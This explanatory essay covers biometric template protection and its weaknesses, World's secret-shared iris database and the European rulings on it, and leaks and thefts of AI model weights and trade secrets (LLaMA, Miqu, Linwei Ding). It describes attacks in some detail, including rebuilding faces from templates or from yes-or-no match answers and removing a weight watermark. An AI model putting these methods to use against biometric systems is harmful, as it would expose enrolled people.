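An attacker does not need to know how the face recognition software works inside. In *LBFTI* (2026), an attack of this type, the attacker has only the stolen template and the ability to run photographs through the software. With enough pairs of photographs and templates, the attacker can train a neural network to reconstruct a face from a template. *LBFTI*'s criteria for success include fooling a different recognition system that was not used in training. An attacker who met this criterion could use a face rebuilt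 from one company's database against another company.

Prabhakar and colleagues applied the same idea to face templates protected by fuzzy extractors. Their attack, PIPE, succeeded more than 60% of the time against existing designs. Several of those designs had looked safe only because earlier attacks were weak, with success rates as low as 0.8%.

The weakness was in the helper data. Face templates are lists of ordinary numbers, so these designs use a grid of points in place of codewords, and the helper data records how far the template lies from a grid point. On a grid with lines every 100 units, the helper data for a template at (745, 260) would reveal the 45 and the 60 but not the hundreds. These leftover digits help to identify the person because faces are not spread evenly over the grid.

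To measure the leak, the researchers used a dataset of about 10,000 people to estimate how well an attacker could guess a key. For one version of a design called Facial-FE, the remaining entropy fell from 3.62 bits to 0.024 when the attacker fully used the helper data. This roughly corresponds to an increase in the chance of a correct first guess from 8% to 98%. The test covered only ten enrolments, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as the true entropy of human faces, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. Facial-FE's designers had claimed security only at a setting where the system rejected the right person 70% of the time.

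Prabhakar and colleagues propose a replacement, Snapper-FE, which resisted all the attacks they tried and runs fast enough for practical use. Their security proof depends on how unpredictable face templates are, which nobody has measured well. Published results for fingerprints are more limited. Stragapede and colleagues recovered up to 92% of protected fingerprint templates at the highest overlap, but their underlying fingerprint matcher had an error rate of about 40%, so we can infer little about working systems from that figure.

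### Matching templates without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. A server can measure the distance between an encrypted reading and an encrypted template without seeing either, and whoever holds the key decrypts only the result. The distance is essentially the same as it would be without encryption, so matching is almost as accurate. Researchers also apply the technique to AI models, where the calculations are much larger.

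Matching encrypted biometrics used to be too slow for large databases, but it is now much faster. *CipherFace* (2025) reports that encryption added about 38 milliseconds to a single face check that took 1.6 seconds in total. Searching a database takes longer because the server has to compare the reading with every record. According to *IDFace* (2025), many earlier methods were hundreds of times slower than an unprotected search. IDFace searched a million encrypted faces in 126 milliseconds, about twice the unprotected time. If the time grew in proportion to the number of records, the same equipment would need almost three minutes to search a database the size of Aadhaar. More machines could shorten that, but Aadhaar also has to search for duplicates at every new enrolment.

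These speeds assume that the server does its calculations correctly. A compromised server could return a false match without decrypting anything. *BioZKFHE* (2026) adds a mathematical proof that the server calculated correctly. Confidential searches are now fairly fast, but with this proof, searching 10,000 to 40,000 records still takes about 22 to 44 seconds.

Homomorphic encryption also requires the custodian to protect a key. A thief who takes both the database and the key can decrypt everything, so Stragapede and colleagues rejected the method for phones that an attacker might obtain. The key has to be kept elsewhere, perhaps by a separate organisation or divided among several by secret sharing, which can also split up the iris records themselves. After a theft, the custodian can easily encrypt the templates again with a new key. But the old key still decrypts the thief's copy of the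 database, so the custodian has to destroy every copy of that key before the thief finds one.

Encryption also does not hide whether a reading matched. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the system's yes-or-no answers to many artificial templates. From those answers, the attacker works out the enrolled template and turns it into a face. The rebuilt faces passed the system's check more than 98% of the time, even though the system kept its templates under homomorphic encryption. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (October 2026) reported near-perfect reconstruction of templates from yes-or-no answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the system.

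An attacker can work out an enrolled template from a system's yes-or-no answers. If the system accepts every reading within a fixed distance of the template, the accepted readings form a ball with the template at its centre. An attacker who finds one accepted reading can adjust it until the answer changes from yes to no, which marks a point on the ball's surface. Three points on a circle determine its centre, and for a template of 512 numbers, 513 suitably placed points on the surface are enough. A more accurate matcher does not remove the problem, because the attack uses the same boundary that the system uses to accept the right person.

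The attack needs a working system that will respond to many artificial templates. Limiting failed attempts would slow it, and so would scanners that sign each reading internally, like those Aadhaar has required since 2018. A thief who has copied a fuzzy commitment faces no such limits, because the record contains everything needed to check a guess.

### Why few custodians use it

Nobody seems to publish a count of the biometric systems that protect their templates in these ways. Companies have been selling the idea for a long time. Juels and Wattenberg mention Bioscrypt, a Mytec Technologies product that already used fingerprints to unlock keys but offered no rigorous guarantee of security. IBM promoted its distortions to the press in the 2000s. MIT Technology Review's *changeable fingerprint* compared them to replacement credit card numbers, and an IBM manager said in American Banker's *Will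 IBM's Distortion Tool Spur Biometrics Adoption?* that they could bring biometrics to home banking. Ontario's privacy commissioner promoted a similar approach in *Biometric Encryption*. Yet in 2025 NIST still described the availability of such methods as limited.

Researchers on the Red Cross project used a list of practical requirements to compare the main ways of protecting biometric templates. Homomorphic encryption needed too much computing power for cheap phones. Methods based on hashing, including fuzzy commitment, tended to reduce accuracy, and attackers had already broken some of them. Neural networks trained to protect templates usually worked only with the recognition software they were trained on, and it was unclear how to issue replacements for stolen templates.

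Most fingerprint systems store a list of the points where ridges end or split, and the length of the list varies from one reading to the next. PolyProtect needs a fixed number of values, so Stragapede and colleagues had to switch to the neural network with the 40% error rate. A custodian with millions of conventional fingerprint templates would have to replace its matching software, and perhaps reprocess every stored sample, before it could use PolyProtect.

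Identification is also harder than verification. To verify a claimed identity, the software applies only that person's secret distortion, but to identify someone who hasn't claimed an identity, it has to apply every enrolled person's distortion in turn. In the Ethiopian data, the right person ranked first in 98.1% of searches without protection and in between 93.7% and 97.4% with it. For a search of Aadhaar's size, even a small loss of accuracy would affect a great many people.

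The repeated failures probably discourage buyers too. A bank that chose Facial-FE for its security would now have to change systems. Custodians also have little financial reason to take that risk, since the people in a stolen database bear most of the harm.

### When the original has leaked as well

All these methods assume that the thief has the protected record but not the finger. If the thief also has a good image of the fingerprint, from an older database or a land deed, the software can compute a reading from it just as it would from the finger. In the ten-bit example, a reading of 10010 01001 opens both the original record and its replacement. A third record would not help, because the same reading would open that one too.

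A stolen fuzzy commitment includes the helper data and the hash, which are all anyone needs to test a reading against it. Someone who lifts a fingerprint from a glass can test it against every record in a stolen database and find the owner's name, even if the custodian has cancelled all the records. Methods that rely on a separate secret, such as homomorphic encryption, prevent this as long as that secret stays safe. *Secure Biometrics* (2013), an overview of the field, distinguishes a security breach from a privacy breach, in which an attacker learns some or all of a person's biometric, and notes that either can happen without the other. Renewing a record can repair a security breach but not a privacy breach, because the attacker keeps what they have learned.

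Protecting templates before a theft therefore leaves the thief with much less usable data. Protecting OPM's fingerprints now would do nothing about the 5.6 million sets already stolen, although it would help people whose prints have not yet leaked.

Stored samples are especially dangerous because a thief who finds them next to the protected templates can ignore the templates. The ICO tells custodians that keep samples to restrict access to them. Keeping samples lets a custodian replace every record at once without calling anybody in, but fuzzy commitment lets a custodian replace records without stored samples, as people visit. Each successful visit recovers the codeword, which combines with the helper data to give the original template. The custodian can then make a new record on the spot and delete the template again. People who visit every week would soon have new records, and the custodian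 could delete the old records of people who never come back.

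## World's iris codes: splitting a database among several holders

A custodian can use secret sharing to split each record into pieces, called shares, and give each holder one, instead of encrypting the records under a key that a thief could steal. World, a project formerly called Worldcoin, has used this method since May 2024 to store iris codes from several million people.

### One person, one registration

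World proves that an online user is a human who has registered only once. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. The Worldcoin Foundation, based in the Cayman Islands, took charge of the data in July 2023, and the company Tools for Humanity develops the equipment. The project is still growing. The foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026), and the project launched tools for banks that October (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

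Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies, BayLDA (2025), describes how people enrol. A device called the Orb checks that a live person is in front of it, photographs their irises and converts the pattern into a string of 0s and 1s called the iris code. The Orb signs the code and sends it to World's servers, which compare it with everyone else's. If nothing matches, World stores the code, records the person's new World ID on a blockchain and pays them in cryptocurrency. The person can then use a secret key on their phone to prove that they are registered without revealing who they are.

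Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) explain how iris codes are compared in *Large-Scale MPC*. Each code has 12,800 bits, and a second string, the mask, marks the bits that eyelashes or other obstructions have made unusable. Two codes match if the proportion of usable bits that differ is below a threshold. The software tries 31 slight rotations of each eye, so it makes 62 comparisons for every pair of people.

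### Why deletion is hard

World's check for duplicates, like Aadhaar's, works only if World keeps a record of everyone who has enrolled. Someone who could delete their code could register again, collect a second payment and return under a new World ID to a service that had blocked them. World's app originally listed the iris code as data that users could not delete. The foundation told BayLDA that relying on users' consent to keep the codes would defeat the system's purpose.

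BayLDA was not persuaded, because someone who leaves and comes back normally still has only one valid World ID at a time. Before deleting a code, World could ask the services that use its IDs whether any had blocked that person, and keep the code only if one had. BayLDA also thought that few people would register repeatedly for coins worth about $2 each if they had to wait between registrations.

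This would deal with blocked users, but it would not work for a service that gives each person one vote or voucher, because a returning user would look like a new person and could claim a second. Services could report everyone who had already claimed one, but World might then have to keep the codes of most active users.

### Splitting a bit

Suppose the secret is a single bit, s. The custodian flips a coin to choose another bit, r, then gives r to holder A and s XOR r to holder B. If s is 1 and r is 0, A stores 0 and B stores 1. If s is 1 and r is 1, A stores 1 and B stores 0. Whatever s is, each holder is equally likely to have a 0 or a 1, so a thief who steals only one share learns nothing about s, however much computing power the thief has. XORing the two shares gives s.

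The holders can also replace their shares without scanning anyone again. They agree on a new random bit, and each XORs it with their share. The new shares still combine to give s, but an old share combined with a new one gives a random result. Once both holders have replaced their shares and deleted the old ones, a stolen share is useless, which amounts to revoking it. This achieves what the ISO standard calls renewability, provided the thief does not already have both shares.

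### Comparing codes that nobody can see

To compare two codes, Bloemen and colleagues write each usable bit as 1 or −1 and each masked bit as 0. They multiply the two codes position by position and add the results. Every agreement adds 1 and every disagreement subtracts 1, so a high total means the codes are similar.

XOR shares are inconvenient for this kind of arithmetic, so the researchers use a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It hides each number as the height at x = 0 of a straight line with a random slope. Three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, one each. One point does not determine a line, so a single holder learns nothing about the number, but any two holders could work it out together.

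The table compares two three-bit codes that differ in one position, so the total should be 1. The slopes are 2, 3 and 1 for the new code and 1, 2 and 3 for the stored one.

| | Real values | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New code | 1, −1, 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 3 | 7, 8, 4 |
| Stored code | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 7, 10 |
| Multiply by position and add | 1 | 20 | 61 | 124 |

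Each holder calculates its bottom number from its own shares. Multiplying two straight lines gives a parabola, whose height at x = 0 is the product of the two hidden numbers. Three points determine a parabola, and its height at x = 0 is always three times the first point, minus three times the second, plus the third. The same formula works for the sum of several parabolas:

3 × 20 − 3 × 61 + 124 = 1

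In the real system, numbers wrap around at 65,536, like hours on a clock, which makes each share look completely random. Division does not always work in such arithmetic, so Bloemen and colleagues pack the bits in pairs into a more elaborate number system where the method still works. The holders compare the total with the threshold while it is still split, without ever revealing it, and one chosen server learns only whether there was a match. The holders can combine the answers so that nobody learns which stored code matched.

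### Speed and distance

Bloemen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, tested the system with eight Nvidia H100 processors for each of the three holders. It checked 32 people against 4,194,304 stored codes in 1.94 seconds, making 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Janus, an earlier system to stop people from registering twice for humanitarian aid, made about 400 comparisons a second with homomorphic encryption. The new method made 690,000 a second on a single processor core, with codes more than six times as long.

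World wanted to check ten people a second against tens of millions of codes. For 10 million codes, that means 6.2 billion comparisons a second, about one and a half times what the tested machines could do. The holders would also have to exchange about 130 gigabytes every second, so the researchers expected the holders' machines to be in the same data centre. This conflicts with the purpose of splitting the codes, because one intruder or one dishonest cloud company could then reach all the shares.

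The design assumes that at least two of the three holders are honest. It also assumes that every holder follows the procedure, although the researchers say they can adapt it to withstand holders who tamper with the calculation.

### Who held the first shares

The version that World introduced in May 2024 was simpler and gave less protection. Its two holders were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and the foundation's subsidiary, Worldcoin Europe. BayLDA found that both received every newcomer's complete code to compare with their shares. Only the stored codes were split, so an intruder at either company could have collected complete new codes as they arrived. In the three-holder design, the Orb splits each new code before sending it.

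The two companies' contracts included a penalty for merging the shares. BayLDA gave that clause little weight, because the foundation could change its instructions and waive the penalty. Both companies also used Amazon's cloud, under Amazon's standard contract.

A government could demand the shares too. Both holders were German companies, so a single country could have ordered both to hand over their shares. Splitting the codes among holders in different countries would make this harder, but it would not stop a government from making the holders run a search together to find out whether a particular person had enrolled.

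World has since moved to splitting the codes into three pieces, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. A third holder helps only if no two of the three answer to the same organisation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Spain*, Tools for Humanity told Spain's regulator in January 2026 that it acted as the sole data controller (the organisation legally in charge of the data) for its planned operations there. If that role covered the pieces, their holders would probably be following one company's instructions.

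### The older codes

From 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024 the foundation stored the iris codes whole, in a database on Amazon's cloud. Firewalls and access controls protected it, but BayLDA considered them insufficient because anyone who got past them could read the codes. The codes had no names attached, and World insists that it uses them only to catch people registering twice, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*. TACEO, the Austrian company that helped design the new system, reports in its post *MPC for iris code uniqueness* that Green nevertheless thought a large collection of real iris codes could be dangerous in itself.

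BayLDA warned, for example, that a thief could match the codes with those in another biometric database, or reconstruct parts of an iris image that might show signs of eye disease. Someone could also enter a stolen code in another country's system as a wanted criminal's. The foundation replied that nobody could link a code to a person without an Orb and World's own software. BayLDA answered that the software was a modified version of a standard method, and that an approximate copy of the code would be enough.

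The Worldcoin Foundation announced in May 2024 that it had moved the codes to the split system and securely deleted the originals. BayLDA had not been able to verify this before its decision, so it ordered the foundation to delete any remaining originals. A World representative told DL News that they did not know how many codes had been deleted (*Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*).

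### Are the shares personal data?

Splitting the codes left users with less control over them for a time. The foundation began letting people delete their iris codes on 2 April 2024 but stopped on 8 May, the day it says it introduced the split system. It argued that because the shares were anonymous, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, did not require it to delete them.

BayLDA (2024) announced on 19 December 2024 that it had ruled against the foundation. It reasoned that two companies following the foundation's instructions were little different from two employees running two databases, so the foundation could easily put the codes back together. It left open whether a truly independent holder would change that conclusion.

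BayLDA also considered the shares personal data in the foundation's hands even while they are apart, because the foundation uses them every day to determine whether a particular person has registered before. This argument is harder for World to answer than the one about merging the shares, because adding independent holders would make the data safer without changing what World uses it for. BayLDA accepted that splitting might improve security, but it had not yet examined the system in technical detail.

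It ordered the foundation to delete the codes and shares gathered through its European operations up to 13 December 2024, obtain explicit consent in future and let users erase their data. Failing to carry out any of these orders would cost the foundation €50,000. The orders take effect only once the decision is final. World appealed to a court in Ansbach that month, and DL News reports that it could continue operating during the appeal. World later paused its German operations while overhauling its scanning stations.

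Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said the ruling concerned practices that the company had already abandoned. The company had stopped storing whole iris codes, but BayLDA's orders also covered the shares. Kieran told Euronews (2024) that without a clear definition of anonymisation, "we lose perhaps our most powerful tool" for protecting privacy.

In March 2024, before Bavaria acted, Spain's data protection agency, AEPD, ordered a temporary halt after complaints that World was scanning minors, giving people too little information and not letting them withdraw consent. JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) reports that a court upheld the halt that month. The company then made a binding promise to stay out of Spain until the end of 2024 or a final Bavarian decision, according to *Worldcoin zobowiązuje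 się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii* (2025) by Poland's data protection authority, UODO.

Tools for Humanity wrote to Spain's data protection agency in January 2026 about its plans to return to the country (AEPD, 2026). On 13 February, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, the agency warned the company that its iris scanning could break the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*, the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law. The relaunch was nevertheless postponed (MLex, *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*, 2026).

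### Stealing the shares years apart

Splitting the database prevents a thief from getting every code by breaking into one holder's database, but the thief can still break into different holders' databases at different times. Unless the holders refresh their shares, a share copied in 2026 can still be combined with one copied from another holder in 2046. BayLDA assumed that iris data needs protection for about 80 years, since people can enrol at 18.

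For each holder, the table uses the same illustrative 2% yearly risk of theft as before. It assumes that thefts are independent, that thieves pool what they steal, and that any two of the three shares reveal the codes.

| Period | One holder with whole codes | Three holders, shares never refreshed | Three holders, shares refreshed every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 18% | 9% | 1% |
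| 40 years | 55% | 58% | 5% |
| 80 years | 80% | 90% | 9% |

If the shares are never refreshed, splitting the database halves the risk over ten years but slightly increases it over 40, because thieves have three holders to target and more time to break into two of them. Refreshing the shares removes most of the risk, because thieves then have to take two in the same year. Bloemen and colleagues do not describe refreshing the stored shares. The risk would be higher if holders used the same cloud, since one break-in could expose two shares.

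### Photographs kept elsewhere

A thief with good photographs of people's irises does not need the shares. The Orb normally deletes its images after computing the code, but in the version BayLDA examined, users could agree to let the foundation keep photographs of their faces and eyes. The foundation wanted the photographs for research, and so that users would not have to return to an Orb if the method for computing the codes changed. The Orb encrypted the photographs before sending them, but the foundation's servers could decrypt them.

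In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images itself "unnecessary and excessive" and ordered the project to stop operating in the city, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024).

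## AI models and secrets leaked by people with permission to hold them

Iris codes can be split among several holders because none of them needs a whole code, but someone who runs an AI model on their own computers normally needs all of its weights. A developer that lets others run its model themselves therefore has to trust them with a complete copy. Meta gave model weights to selected researchers in 2023, and the French company Mistral gave weights to selected customers soon afterwards. Both sets of weights ended up on the public internet. Google kept its AI secrets inside the company, but an engineer with permission to read them spent almost a year copying them.

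### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. The public could not download them. Researchers applied through an online form, and Meta said it would approve applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, a link to the models' files appeared on the forum 4chan, as The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reports.

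The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file can pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The four models have about 118 billion weights in total, which at two bytes each take up roughly 236 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. Somebody proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Analytics India Magazine took one such proposal as a dig at Meta's application process, because the link to the application form appeared alongside it.

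The magazine also reports that the leaker, who used the name llamanon, released the files with a unique identifier for tracing leaks still in them. If this unconfirmed report is right, Meta could have worked out whose copy was leaked. Days later, the magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted, and the torrent was still available.

Meta eventually sent takedown requests. On 20 March it made a copyright complaint to GitHub about a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub removed the program the next day. By then the torrent had been spreading for 17 days. A complaint could reach GitHub, a business with an address and lawyers, more easily than the people sharing the torrent, who were scattered and mostly anonymous.

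Takedowns and licence terms restrain people who were going to behave well anyway. Stanford researchers trained a version of LLaMA, called Alpaca, to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* cites Alpaca and complains that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. That same March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. It contained none of Meta's weights, so Meta had no obvious claim against it, but it made the leaked copies useful to people without specialised hardware.

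After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". It is hard to check whether LLaMA caused any, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. *Runaway LLaMA* acknowledged the risk but said that earlier open models had done much more good than harm so far.

In July 2023, Meta itself made the leak less important by releasing Llama 2, a better model that almost anyone could download. The leaked weights had given people without permission a head start of less than five months.

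### Miqu and its watermark

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user called miqudev uploaded a model named Miqu-1-70B to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that it beat Mistral Medium, a model from the AI company Mistral, in some tests by enthusiasts, and beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company tended to release models without announcing them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said the leaker was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat.

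The leaked copy of Miqu was only about four months out of date, though Mensch called it an old model. Mistral had made Miqu by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few customers. It had finished the main training by the time it released its first public model, in September 2023.

It was also quantised, meaning someone had rounded each weight to take up less space. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four bits, with some loss of accuracy. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, users begged Mensch to publish the 16-bit version, which had not leaked. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* came from further training on a copy in which somebody had converted the rounded weights back to a more precise format. Converting the weights can't restore the lost detail, but training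 can improve the model in other ways.

Mensch said the leaked version was watermarked, but not how the watermark worked or whether it had led Mistral to the employee.

1. The developer picks a million of the model's weights and, for each customer, a secret random pattern of pluses and minuses.
2. It adds 0.001 to each chosen weight where that customer's pattern has a plus, and subtracts 0.001 where it has a minus. Changes this small should barely affect how the model behaves.
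3. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, flips the sign of each difference where the pattern has a minus, and takes the average.

If the copy came from that customer, the average is about 0.001. With any other customer's pattern, the pluses and minuses cancel and the average is close to zero.

This kind of mark can survive a lot of damage. Suppose that rounding and further training shift each weight at random by about 0.01, ten times the size of the mark. Averaged over a million weights, the random shifts shrink by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million, to about 0.00001. The mark is still 100 times larger. It is less safe against someone who learns the pattern and subtracts it, or who averages many customers' copies.

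After the leak, Mistral could have used a watermark of this kind to identify which customer to stop trusting and to help prove that the file was its own. The watermark could not have stopped anyone from running the model or shown where the copies had gone. The developer also needs access to the weights to look for the mark, which it won't have if a thief keeps them on private machines. For some other watermarks, the developer trains the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. The developer can test for these if the thief offers the model to the public, but not if the thief uses it in private.

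A watermark is probably most useful as a deterrent before a leak, and only if recipients know about it and expect consequences. Mistral seems not to have asked Hugging Face to remove Miqu, and the discussion on the model's page was titled "Might consider attribution", a request only for credit. A customer's employee who watched these events would have seen little reason to fear a watermark. Mistral had little reason to be harsh about a model it had already moved on from, but the same leniency would be a poor precedent for a more dangerous one.

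### Linwei Ding's two thousand pages

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. The documents described the computers on which Google trains and runs its models, including its custom AI chips, the networking between them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. None of the charges concerned model weights.

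Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes, the note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network, but it missed these uploads, probably because each PDF was a new file with nothing to connect it to the original. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the company also required two-factor authentication and recognised devices, and logged what employees did. The lack of a second factor had helped OPM's intruder, but Ding could pass every such check without hacking because he had his own account and laptop.

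Meanwhile, he was pursuing a career in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still employed by Google. One of Zhisuan's documents included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

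Google became suspicious only after Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, over 18 months after the first upload. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not plan to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. That day and on two others that week, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was there, when he was in China. Ding resigned on 26 December. Google then learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, so it locked his laptop remotely and checked surveillance footage. On 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing, the FBI searched his home and found the files in an online account.

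Evidence at the trial showed that Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He therefore downloaded them after swearing he had deleted them, which made his signed statement worthless. A custodian can check that its own copy is gone, but it has to take other people's word that they have deleted theirs.

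The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. Google did detect Ding's upload in December 2023, but it had missed his earlier uploads for months, and it locked him out because it learned of a public presentation. If Ding had avoided investor conferences, Google might have taken much longer to lock him out.

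The count of files Ding took grew during the case, as OPM's count of stolen fingerprints had. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and a second, in February 2025, more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice. At the trial, prosecutors focused on 105 documents that they said were trade secrets. Their experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

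His lawyers replied that Google had not treated the documents as secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they argued that many were open to more than 160,000 employees and contractors, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already in patents. The jury rejected this defence, but the law requires only that a company take reasonable measures, which need not be strong. If the lawyers' number was right, Google was relying on the honesty of more than 160,000 people.

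On 29 January 2026 the jury took three hours to find Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found evidence that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", but none that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of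 five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That counted in Ding's favour on the espionage charges, but it reflects badly on Google, which took a year and a half to notice the theft and might have missed a more careful thief.

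The damage may be smaller than in the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. Ding's lawyers said he never used, sold or passed on the documents, and the FBI reached him before his flight. Nobody can rule out another copy, but none has turned up in public.

Ding's method would not have worked for weights. At 500 numbers to a page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill 140 million pages, whereas he took about 2,000. An insider who wants weights has to move a very large file or persuade someone to hand it over, as Meta and Mistral did voluntarily. Infrastructure secrets are easier to take and may stay useful for longer, because knowledge of how to build a supercomputer can help train several generations of models.

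### No confirmed theft since

No theft of weights from a leading AI company appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Suppose that someone begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that a theft took place, and that 30% of such thefts would have come to light by now. Having heard of none, they should lower their estimate to

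(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If 90% of thefts became known, the estimate would fall to about 2%. These starting figures are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of the true ones.

The public knows about LLaMA and Miqu because the leakers published them. Any leaker who wants an audience will be noticed within days, so the absence of reports is good evidence that nobody has posted a leading company's secret model online. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one and kept it private. A foreign intelligence service would hide its copy, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer not to tell its customers and investors. Investigations are also slow. Almost 22 months passed between Ding's first upload and the announcement of charges against him, so a similar theft that began in the spring of 2025 might not become public until early 2027.

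In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without its weights. The accusation is slight evidence that those six companies had not stolen weights, since a company that had a model's weights would have less need to send it huge numbers of questions. But a company could have stolen one model's weights and distilled the others, and the agencies might keep quiet about a theft they were still investigating.

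### How quickly a stolen model falls behind

Most of a stolen model's commercial value comes from being better than free models, and that advantage now disappears quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that downloadable models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, and with GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

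These figures come from different tests, so the trend is less smooth than it looks, and some tests make downloadable models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The gap may also be wider for the abilities that matter most to security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was still six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

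Cheap legal models also make a stolen model harder to sell, because few honest businesses would risk buying one when a legal model does the same work. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than the leading ones.

A stolen model's ability to do harm does not fall in this way, and better software or further training may make the model more capable, as happened to LLaMA and Miqu. But the world around the model can change, as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit and defenders get better tools.

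Criminals can eventually download a model as capable as an old stolen one, which is a good reason to worry less about old thefts. From then on, the theft adds little to the danger, though the danger remains. Most of the harm caused by the theft therefore falls in the period before a downloadable model catches up. The length of that period depends on when the thief copies the model, as the table shows for two possible gaps.

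| When the thief copies the model | Head start if downloadable models are 4 months behind | Head start if they are 12 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 15 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months after release | None | 6 months |

The calculation assumes that somebody will publish a model with the same abilities. If developers decide that a particular ability is too dangerous to publish, the head start could last much longer.

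### Models that nobody has released

The top row of the table probably understates the risk from an unreleased model. Competitors can't study and distil a model they have no access to, as they do with released ones, so they may take longer to catch up. The thief can distil it without limit, and nobody can stop this by closing an account.

Defenders are also less prepared when a model is stolen before its release. Once a company releases a model, security teams elsewhere can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, and researchers can publish warnings about what it does. A thief who takes it before then may have several months in which almost nobody outside the developer knows that such attacks are possible.

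A copy stolen midway through training may also lack the safeguards that a thief would have to remove from a finished model, because developers do much of the training to refuse dangerous requests towards the end. And if the developer has held the model back because it is dangerous, there will be no release date to count from.

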